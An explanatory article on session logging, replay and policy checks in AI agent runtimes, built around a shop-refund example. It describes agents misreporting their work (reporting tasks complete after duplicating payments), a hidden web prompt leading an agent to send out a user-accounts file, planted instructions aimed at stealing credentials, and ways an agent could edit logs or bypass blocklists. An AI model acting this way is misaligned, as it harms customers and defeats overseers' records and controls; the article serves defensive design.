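# Replayable session recording and policy enforcement built into AI agent runtimes

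## What are session recording and policy enforcement in an agent runtime?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. The model only produces text. An agent's runtime is all the software that turns this text into actions, such as running commands, opening files and contacting a payment company. A runtime records sessions if it keeps a log of each run, ideally one that an engineer can replay. It enforces policy if it checks each action against machine-readable rules before the action takes effect.

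Session recording and policy enforcement both predate language models, and the theory of enforcement goes back to military computing in the early 1970s. Agents make both more pressing because their behaviour can't be predicted by reading code, as an ordinary program's can. An agent chooses its next step while it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

### The parts of a deployed agent

The central program is the harness, which calls the model in a loop. On each turn, it sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness passes the call on, waits for the result, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. The model has no direct access to a database or a bank account, because every tool call goes through the harness,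 which can pass it on or block it.

Many tools sit on servers run by others, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for reaching them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced it. By July 2026, when its maintainers released a major revision, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP tool call is a short message containing the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and its arguments. In the maintainers' example, the call uses a tool named `search` to look for otters.

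The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools but does little to control what passes between them. Its specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends that clients log tool use for audit and give a human the chance to refuse a call. The MCP maintainers acknowledge that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. An agent can therefore comply with MCP even if its client keeps no record of tool calls and does not check them.

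Agents that write and run code usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. A session is one bounded run of an agent, from its task to its last action. (Usage varies. Anthropic gives the name "session" to the log of the run, and MCP had protocol-level sessions of its own until the July revision.)

### One refund, step by step

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers and give it three tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The shop's policy is that a refund may not exceed what the customer paid, and a staff member must approve any refund above £200.

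A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and that a manager has already promised £600 in compensation over the phone. The harness sends this message to the model along with the shop's instructions. The model calls `look_up_order`, and the order server returns a record of one £60 kettle delivered nine days ago. The model then calls `issue_refund` for £600, based on the customer's claim.

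No money has moved yet, because the £600 payment is still only a few lines of text in the harness. The policy check acts at this stage. The payment waits between the harness and the payment tool, at the enforcement point, until the check has finished. The check compares the £600 with the sum the customer paid. It has to fetch that sum from the order database, because the model could supply a wrong figure by mistake and the payment would then pass. The check refuses the payment, and the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of its call. The model tries again with £60, the payment goes through, and the agent emails the customer.

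The recorder runs throughout the session, storing the customer's message, every model response, and every tool call with its result, in order. For each check, it also stores a decision record containing the verdict, the inputs and the version of the policy that applied. If forty more customers mention the same manager next week, the shop's staff can look up what the agent read and tried to do each time.

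*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents an open-source runtime built around this split between the action a model proposes and the action the surrounding application authorises. Its list of threats includes the "confused deputy", an agent that uses a legitimate power for a purpose nobody intended, which is roughly what happened with the £600. It also includes repudiation, where nobody can tell which tool call or decision caused a failure. A policy check addresses the confused deputy, and a recorder addresses repudiation. The design makes permissions and records explicit parts of the runtime, but it doesn't formally guarantee safety.

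### Logs, traces and replayable records

Engineers use these words loosely, but the differences matter once something has gone wrong. A log is meant to be read, and it contains only the events that someone decided in advance to record. The shop's log might contain "refund refused, order 4417" and, a few seconds later, "refund issued, £60".

In monitoring, a trace breaks a request into timed steps and shows which step triggered which, so an engineer can see where the time went. Model Context Protocol (2026) standardised trace fields that let one trace follow a tool call from the host application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next. Monitoring software that supports OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data, then displays the whole path as a single tree. The shop's trace might show that the refund call took 40 milliseconds, but it need not include any of the customer's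 message.

A replayable record also has to hold everything the original run took in that it could not recompute, such as a model response, a tool result or the time of day. Replay re-executes the session's code and supplies these recorded results where they were first used. When the harness calls the model or the payment tool, it gets last Tuesday's result from storage, and no customer receives a second £60. If a result is missing, the replay can't faithfully continue past that point. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this kind of log, which records every model call, tool call and result.

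Giving the agent the same task again is a poor substitute for a recording, because a model's output varies from run to run and vendors change models without changing the version name. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that included 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Five were complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results. A stored session avoids this problem because nobody has to run the model again. The shop's record would show everything the model had received as input before the £600 request, but it wouldn't explain why the model accepted the customer's claim.

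### Instructions, judges and rules

The simplest way for the shop to try to prevent the £600 refund is to tell the model in its prompt never to refund more than the customer paid. Such instructions do affect what models do, but the model receives both the shop's instruction and the customer's message as text. If it gives the customer's message more weight, it can call the refund tool, and no other check will block the payment.

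Another option is to have a second model, the judge, read the proposed call and score it. Judges can handle questions that nobody knows how to write as code, such as whether an email to one customer reveals something about another. But they are sometimes wrong, and somebody has to choose the score at which they block a call.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) shows how checking each message separately against a threshold can miss the combined risk. An agent is about to send an outside service a request that draws on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the probability that each message is sensitive as 0.45 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, both messages pass, and so does the request. But if the two messages' sensitivity is independent, the probability that at least one is sensitive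 is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75), or about 0.59.

A rule in code just compares numbers and refuses any refund larger than the sum paid. It always gives the same answer for the same inputs, however the customer words their message. But it catches only the problems its author anticipated. A rule that checks each call separately, for example, would let the agent refund £60 twice for one kettle.

To catch that, the check has to keep track of earlier calls, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues set out the standard form for doing so. The check holds a state *s*, which for the shop might be the total already refunded on each order. When the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the check suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy Π then maps that new state to Allow or Block. If £60 has already been refunded, a second £60 would bring the total to £120, so Π returns Block. The check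 keeps the old state, and the agent receives an explanation it can act on. If Π had returned Allow, the call would have gone ahead and the new state would have replaced the old one.

Runtimes can combine judges with rules. A runtime enforces the judge's verdicts if its harness blocks every call the judge rejects, even though the judge can make mistakes. If the harness only returns the verdict to the agent as advice, the agent can ignore it, just as it can ignore an instruction in the prompt.

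### The reference monitor

The classic account of such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people might write programs to get at files they had no right to see. Anderson recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it meets the first two conditions.

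Anderson applied these conditions to the HIS 635, a computer of the time, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the memory check did not always run, because programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check switched off. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to verify, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

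Anderson remarks that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it has to be tamper-proof and verifiable too. This applies directly to agents. If the shop's harness can reach the payment service without going through the policy check, the shop is trusting the whole harness and every library in it.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated the no-exceptions condition as a general principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because authority can change in the meantime. For example, if a manager approves a £250 refund on Monday and the customer's bank reverses the charge on Wednesday, the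 approval should no longer count on Friday.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered whether a good record could replace prevention. Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will know. They thought the approach seldom suited computers, because a clever attacker can repair the damage and erase the evidence. It also wouldn't suit the shop, which would still be £540 out of pocket after a £600 refund, even with a perfect record of it.

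A judge model fails the last of Anderson's conditions because nobody can test a large neural network completely, though a short rule in code can meet it. Whether a check meets the other two conditions depends on the runtime around it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume both in their analysis, where the attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor or rewrite the policy. Their mathematical results hold only where a runtime makes those assumptions true.

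### Two questions to ask of any control

A runtime primitive is a basic function that the runtime supplies to every agent it runs, as an operating system supplies files and processes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the same comparison. When session recording is a primitive, a team building a refund agent does not have to write its own recorder, just as a programmer does not have to write a disk driver to save a file. The alternative is an added-on control, which is a recorder or check attached to an agent system designed without it.

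A control built into an agent runtime is not necessarily secure. Anderson saw "little chance" of securing a system by retrofit, and the remark still has some merit. But the same study proposed exploring a small control program that would run beneath whatever operating system users chose. Such protection does not depend on the software above it being well designed. Whether the runtime's designers included a control is therefore a separate question from whether the agent can change it, either through tool calls or through code that it runs.

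Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept its built-in event log, harness and sandbox in a single container. That container also held credentials and ran whatever code Anthropic's model, Claude, produced. An attacker who planted instructions in something Claude read only had to get it to look through its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic wrote about this risk and about sessions lost when containers failed. It didn't write about log tampering, but code running in the same container as the log may have been able to alter it.

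The redesigned service is also built in, and its controls are out of the agent's reach. The log is now kept outside the harness, and the harness runs outside the container. Credentials for MCP tools stay in a vault. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness holds it. None of these controls checks the content of a call, so the proxy would send a £600 refund with valid credentials unless something else checked the amount.

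A control can also be added after an agent is built and kept outside the agent's reach. The shop could put a gateway between an existing agent and the refund server without changing the agent's code. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that the July 2026 revision makes this easier, because each web request now names its method and tool in the headers, which a gateway can read without opening the message. From the tool's name alone, the gateway could only block all refunds or none. To limit refunds by amount, the gateway must read the message body, or the server must mark the amount for copying into a header. The Model Context Protocol specification allows such copying for whole numbers and text but not for decimals, so it would be better for the shop to express amounts in pence. The gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, so its coverage depends on where it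 is placed.

That leaves the added-on control within the agent's reach. Suppose the shop's agent has a command line in its sandbox for working on spreadsheets, and a developer later saves a script in the sandbox that logs every command to a text file and refuses any on a blocklist. The agent can edit the text file, delete the script or run a forbidden program under another name. It might also damage the record without intending to evade the control. For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete a large file of old commands.

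## What must be recorded, and when?

An engineer can replay a session only if its log holds every value that the session took in and could not recompute. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give the most formal list of what that means. Their recorder, SymTrace, handles systems in which several agents work together, and it stores each run as a bundle:

*S* = ⟨*T*, *s*₀, *c*, *G*, *O*, *R*⟩

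*T* is the task, *s*₀ the starting state and *c* the configuration. *R* holds the boundary records, which pair each request to a model or tool with its result. *G* is a graph of which events depended on which others, and *O* is the order in which they happened. The shop's refund agent needs all of this, plus a record of who authorised it to act, which the bundle doesn't include.

### The contents of the log

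The largest item to record is the exact context sent to the model, meaning the instructions, the conversation so far and the tool definitions. Rebuilding this text later from a stored template could introduce small differences that affect the model's output. Baltes and colleagues cite a finding that prompt formatting alone can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The log also needs the model's version and the settings the harness actually sent, which may differ from those in its configuration file. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 agent runs on made-up compliance and data-repair cases. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.) But the requests had left the setting out, so those models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who trusted the logs would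 have misjudged how much the models vary at temperature zero. Some current frontier models may not accept a temperature at all, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

The log should include each raw model response alongside the harness's interpretation of it. When Khatchadourian's test program could not find a valid decision in a response, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. The log should also include the full arguments and results of every tool call. The same program rewrote the logs of cases in which the agent's decision had varied between runs, replacing the tool outputs with empty lists. Those are the cases an engineer would want to investigate. Storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, would not have made the outputs recoverable, because a hash can show that a value changed but not what it was before.

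Clock readings and random values are easy to forget to record. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the harness works out the kettle's age from the computer's clock, the kettle will be too old in a replay next month, and the replay will take a different path. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a recorder that saves the input and output of each function a developer has marked as a boundary. It does not record clock or database reads inside those functions, and any unmarked call runs live during replay.

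Parallel events add another difficulty. If the model requests two orders at once, the results can arrive in either sequence, which changes the conversation in its next input. The dependency graph *G* permits both sequences, so SymTrace stores *O* separately. Chronicle doesn't yet capture parallel tool calls.

Replay re-executes the harness, so the log must record which harness version, configuration and tools were used. SymTrace's guarantee applies only if these stay fixed and the code always does the same thing given the same state and inputs.

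Records of authority are more useful for finding out who allowed a payment than for re-running the code. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, counts a decision record as complete if someone could use it to re-evaluate the decision and check that the record hasn't been altered, without needing the agent's reasoning or any live system. For a refund above £200, the record would include the policy version, the sums compared and the staff member's approval. The log should also identify the person the agent was working for. In Anthropic's hosted service, each session refers to its user's stored credentials by ID, and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says this is partly to keep track of that user.

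### A log for the refund agent

The table shows a log of the session in which a customer asked for £600 for a broken kettle. It leaves out the policy check on the order lookup and the closing email.

| No. | Time | Event | Actor | Caused by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | session started | runtime | – | harness 3.2, instructions v14, policy v7, tool list; acting for the customer on order 4417 |
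| 2 | 10:02:11 | message received | customer | 1 | full text, including the claim about £600 |
| 3 | 10:02:12 | model requested | harness | 2 | exact context, model name, settings as sent |
| 4 | 10:02:15 | model responded | model | 3 | `look_up_order`, order 4417 |
| 5 | 10:02:15 | tool returned | order server | 4 | one kettle, £60, delivered 1 September |
| 6 | 10:02:16 | model requested | harness | 5 | exact context, model name, settings as sent |
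| 7 | 10:02:19 | model responded | model | 6 | `issue_refund`, £600 |
| 8 | 10:02:19 | policy decided | policy check | 7 | block: asked £600, paid £60, refunded so far £0; policy v7 |
| 9 | 10:02:20 | model requested | harness | 8 | exact context, now with the refusal |
| 10 | 10:02:22 | model responded | model | 9 | `issue_refund`, £60 |
| 11 | 10:02:22 | policy decided | policy check | 10 | allow: asked £60, paid £60, refunded so far £0; policy v7 |
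| 12 | 10:02:22 | refund intended | harness | 11 | £60, order 4417, key `rf-81c2` |
| 13 | 10:02:24 | tool returned | payment service | 12 | £60 paid |

The columns follow the event format of ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime described in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026). An engineer can use the "caused by" column to trace the payment back, one event at a time, to the customer's message.

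### Computing state from the log

Most programs keep only the current state and overwrite it. The shop's database might have a field for the amount refunded on each order, which changes from £0 to £60 and keeps no trace of how it got there. Event sourcing, an established pattern in data systems, keeps the events and computes the state from them. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th event and *f* is a fixed rule for updating the state, then

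*s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

For the shop, *f* adds the amount of each completed refund to that order's total and ignores every other event. The total is £0 after event 11 and £60 after event 13. Because the same rule works for any point in the past, the shop can recover the total available to the policy check when it allowed a payment.

ActiveGraph applies this to everything, including the agent's rules and any changes to them. In its demonstration, an agent researches three companies for an investor. The run produces 671 events, including those from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The runtime uses these events to compute a graph of 93 objects, such as documents and claims, and 76 relations between them. A reader can trace a revenue figure in the final memo to the model call that produced it.

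This works only if the agent's code takes the time from the event's timestamp, gets new IDs from the runtime, and contacts the outside world only through the framework. ActiveGraph doesn't enforce these rules in advance. Code that reads the clock directly will run normally and even pass the default replay. Only a strict replay, which compares every event, will detect the mistake. A team that never runs one could find out during an incident that its logs don't replay.

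Event sourcing also has operational drawbacks. ActiveGraph has no checkpoints, so it would replay a million-event session from the beginning, and changing the event format requires migrating old logs. Nakajima leaves open how to order events when several machines write at once. The paper demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't test whether agents built this way do their tasks better.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

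Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service from April 2026, is a large commercial runtime with an external session log. The original design used a single container, so the agent could edit files directly and nobody had to design interfaces between services. But if the container failed, the session log was lost.

The single container was also hard to debug. Anthropic's engineers could watch a session only through a live stream of its events, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container, but the container often held customer data, so they effectively couldn't debug it.

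In the redesigned service, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, through `execute(name, input)`, which returns text. If the sandbox stops working, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude. If Claude retries the call, the service can build a new sandbox with `provision({resources})`.

The harness is just as replaceable. As it works, it writes each event to the session with `emitEvent(id, event)`. If it crashes, the service starts another with `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event. `getEvents()` can read any part of the log.

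The service keeps credentials for MCP tools in a vault. It also protects the credentials for Git, which programmers use to share code. When it creates the sandbox, it uses the access token to set up the Git connection, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token.

The redesign also made sessions start faster. In the old design, every session waited for a container to start and copy the customer's code, even if the agent never ran a command. A harness can now call the model as soon as it has read the pending events, and it requests a container only when it needs one. The time to the first token, the first fragment of the model's reply, fell by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile. Anthropic doesn't give the absolute times. The speedup comes from skipping or delaying containers, which an external log makes possible, so we can learn little from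 these figures about the overhead of logging itself.

Customers can also read the log. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the service keeps a session's history until the customer deletes the session. A program that loses its connection can open a new stream, list the past events and skip the ones it has already seen.

### Why the log must outlive the context window

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long sessions outgrow it. The harness then replaces older messages with a summary (compaction) or trims old tool results. Both remove details from the context, and Anthropic notes that it's hard to know which ones later turns will need. If the context window held the only copy, those details are lost. Managed Agents keeps the originals in the session log, where the harness can retrieve them with `getEvents()`.

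Compaction also matters to anyone investigating afterwards. Suppose the kettle customer argues for fifty messages, and a summary turns "the customer claims that a manager promised £600" into "a manager promised £600". To explain the refund request that follows, an investigator needs both the customer's original message and the summary the model read in its place. So the log should record the compaction as its own event, for which Anthropic's service has the type `agent.thread_context_compacted`. The log may still not show what the model saw, because the harness can rearrange or filter events before passing them on. The log must therefore store each request as sent or identify the exact code that built it.

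### A crash in the middle of a refund

Timing matters most when an action can't be undone. Suppose the policy check has allowed the £60 refund. The harness sends the request and the payment service pays the customer, but the harness crashes before storing the result. A new harness starts and reads the log.

If the old harness logged tool calls only after they finished, the log stops at event 11 and has no record of the payment request. The new harness therefore sends the refund again, and the customer gets a second £60. If the policy check takes its running total from this log, it will allow the second refund because the total is still £0.

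To prevent this, the harness writes event 12 before it contacts the payment service. The event records the intended refund, with the order, the amount and an idempotency key, a unique label for this refund. The harness waits for storage to confirm the write and then sends the request with the key attached. After the crash, the new harness finds event 12 without a result. The record doesn't show whether the customer has been paid, but the harness can safely repeat the request with the same key. If the payment went through the first time, the payment service recognises the key and returns the original result. If the crash came before the request went out, the repeated request makes the only payment.

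*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this procedure produces exactly one effect, provided that the service acts on each key at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome. Li also proves that asking the payment service whether the refund exists before trying again is not enough. Until a delayed request takes effect, every query returns the same answer as if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the refund after a lost request must resend the request at some point. If the original request is merely delayed past that point, the agent will still resend it, and the customer will be refunded twice.

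Li tested how much this matters, using six simulated services, nine models and 25,930 runs. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Letting every non-repeatable action accept a key cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

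Waiting before the check is a weaker remedy unless the longest possible delay is short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave exactly one effect in 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys that the software attached automatically, the figures were 94% and a minute and a half.

When keys were available, all duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". This is a good reason for the harness, rather than the model, to create the key and keep it in the log. The model's own account can't replace the log either, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

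Some refunds don't need this protection. In Li's simulated billing service, repeating a charge bills the customer again, but repeating a refund has no further effect. A real payment service might treat two partial refunds as separate payments, so the shop should check before assuming that repeating a refund is harmless.

How the harness makes the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines it as a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current block of time. If a harness recomputes the key after a long outage, the time block may have changed, which would produce a different key. Two genuine £60 refunds on one order within the same block would share a key, and the customer would receive only the first. A random key stored with each intention avoids both problems.

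The service must also remember the key for long enough. By default, the tool interface in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognises a repeated key for 24 hours, so a harness that crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday could still pay twice. Once the key has expired, the harness should look up the order's refunds or ask a member of staff. For services that accept no keys, *Verified Tool Calls* recommends checking before each retry and describes the remaining danger as a small window, but Li's 56% suggests the window can be wide when requests are slow.

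### Recording in the harness, on the network or in the operating system

The harness is the natural place to record a session, because it assembles the model's context and handles every tool call. But it can't record what happens inside a tool. If the agent runs a script, the harness stores the command and the text it returned, but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted. Programs that keep their own records don't automatically supply this missing information. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so someone has to configure each one.

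A network proxy between the agent and the servers it calls can record traffic without any change to the agent's code, but it may not store full messages. Redpanda's *Self-Managed Agent Telemetry Reference* describes a commercial gateway that records the cost, token counts and delays of calls routed through it. Prompts, responses and tool calls appear in the telemetry only if the agent exports them itself. Even a proxy that stored full messages would miss changes to local files, the harness's clock readings and any traffic that took another route.

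A recorder in the operating system can observe every program on the machine. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on eBPF, a way to run small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. The recorder reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text. It also records the processes the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make.

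To link each action to the model response that led to it, AgentSight then follows the tree of processes descending from the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and matches file names, web addresses and commands in the response against those in the system's records. In one test, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page where a hidden prompt got the agent to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole chain, condensed 521 events into 37 and passed them to a second model, which flagged the attack. Recording slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, though each figure is based on only three runs with AgentSight and three without.

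Recording in the operating system has gaps too. AgentSight could record the shop's harness connecting to the payment service, but not what happened on the payment service's own machines. It also has to infer which responses led to which actions. It could miss the link if an agent uses the system's scheduler to run a script at midnight, because the script starts outside both the time window and the agent's process tree.

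Replay requires recording in the harness, because only a recorder there can capture the exact context together with the policy decisions and clock readings. A recorder in the operating system is most useful as a cross-check. If it records a file deletion that no command in the harness's log explains, an engineer can start by investigating that deletion.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

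*Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out names for what agents do, for use in OpenTelemetry, the common format for monitoring data. A span is one timed step. A trace of the kettle session would have an `invoke_agent` span for the run, `chat` spans for the model calls and `execute_tool` spans for the lookup and the refund. The conventions have separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered, which helps when a vendor substitutes one model for another.

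Following the conventions isn't enough to make a record replayable, because the system instructions and the messages sent to the model are opt-in. For a span covering an agent's run, the conventions always require only two fields, the type of operation and the provider's name. They recommend recording the temperature and token counts.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field and the addition of MCP. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository, which still had no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). OpenTelemetry says older recording tools should keep using the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so two products that both follow its guidance may label the same thing differently.

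Vendors tend to treat traces as a by-product. OpenAI builds an agent's trace only after a turn ends, which suits monitoring but wouldn't help a harness that crashed mid-turn. It is safer to write the event log first and produce the trace from it, because nobody can rebuild a full log from a trace that left out the messages.

### Removing secrets before storage

A log that holds the exact context will also hold any card number a customer types into the chat. The recorder should remove the number before the first write, because an append-only log is awkward to edit and copies soon spread to backups and test suites. Chawla and Koul's recorder, which adds about 23 microseconds per crossing, removes secrets at this stage and keeps the structure that later tests rely on.

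Removing sensitive data makes replay less exact. If the shop's code checks the last four digits of a card, a replay with those digits blanked out may take a different path. Replacing each card number with a consistent label, such as "card A", at least shows when two messages mention the same card. New requests made during replay also have to go through the same removal step, or they won't match the stored ones.

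It's better still if a secret never reaches the recorder. In Managed Agents, the harness doesn't handle the credentials for MCP tools, so it can't write them to the log unless a tool returns one. The shop can't withhold a customer's address in this way if the agent needs it to arrange a replacement kettle.

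## What does replay reproduce if the model is not deterministic?

Replay reproduces what a session's code did with the model's recorded responses. The model doesn't run again, so replay works even if the model would respond differently a second time. Hosted models often give different responses to the same input, even with their randomness turned off.

### Why the same prompt gets different responses

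A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

Rounding can change a model's output. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4, for a total of 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different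 text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changing order of additions to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a single user can neither see nor control. Engineers often blame the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) instead, because the cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, since multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

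Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

That split is harmless, but the load on a server can change final answers too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs also matter, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought. Small differences can grow in agents too, because each response becomes part of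 the next prompt.

### What a deterministic model costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the model's basic operations so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With this property, called batch invariance, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. The change also slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate a batch of 1,000 short responses from a smaller model.

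The open-source serving programs SGLang and vLLM now have deterministic modes. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. When a company serves many customers, one customer's need for determinism can also slow other customers' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slower code and cut throughput by 56%.

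Newer designs are much faster. Detent keeps most of the fast code and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects which code runs, so each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch constant and reports 5.4% to 6.9% extra latency in tests with batches of four. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding for a similar purpose. If these figures hold up on busy commercial servers, the slowdown will soon be a weak reason not to offer determinism.

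For now, repeatable output is mainly available to people who run their own models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. With a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices), it gives repeatable output even at a temperature of 0.7. The results still depend on the installation. Detent's guarantee, for example, assumes the same model, serving software, type of GPU and tuned settings.

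Hosted services promise less:

- Anthropic warned users of its API in 2025 that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Its newer Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting altogether, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.
- OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 for "mostly deterministic" outputs, along with a fingerprint that changes when its servers' configuration does. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, says that responses can vary even when both match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from October 2025, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.
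- For Google's models, LangChain describes the seed as a best effort.
- Cohere goes furthest and says that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but an update to the model may invalidate the seed.

A live rerun of the kettle session would differ from the original even if the model were deterministic. The order server would now report that the shop had refunded £60, so the model would receive different input.

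### How often a live rerun takes the same path

Small differences add up over a long session. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step in a live rerun independently matches the original with probability 0.98. The probability that all 50 match is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each step in a 50-step session independently has a 0.98 probability of matching the original when rerun, almost two-thirds of reruns would differ somewhere. With a probability of 0.99 per step, about 61% of reruns would match throughout. With 0.98 and 200 steps, fewer than 2% would. These are only rough estimates because real steps aren't independent. Once an agent takes a different action, it sees different results from then on.

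Luan and colleagues took 54 sessions in which a team of agents had completed a web task and reran each one three times with the same settings, at temperature zero. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed. A developer who saw one of those failures might well blame the last code change.

A rerun can also reach the same decision through different steps. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 made-up data problems three times each, at the provider's default temperature. All three runs agreed on the decision in 84% of cases, but they used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a record with a negative trade price, every run decided to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that alerts a person. In the shop example, one run might request a £60 refund straight away and another might request £600 first. Both would end in a £60 refund, but only the second would help someone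 investigating the £600 request.

The number of reruns also affects such figures. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that all runs agree is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Anyone comparing two agents for consistency should therefore run both the same number of times.

### Serving the recorded responses

A replayer avoids these problems by giving the harness the same stored £600 request every time. Nakajima claims determinism only for reconstructing a run from an existing log.

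The technique is much older than language models. Mozilla developed rr, a debugger for Linux programs, to catch intermittent bugs in Firefox. rr records what the operating system returns to a program and exactly when interruptions occur, and it runs the program's threads one at a time so that their order is repeatable. A developer can then replay the failure as often as necessary, instruction by instruction, and step backwards.

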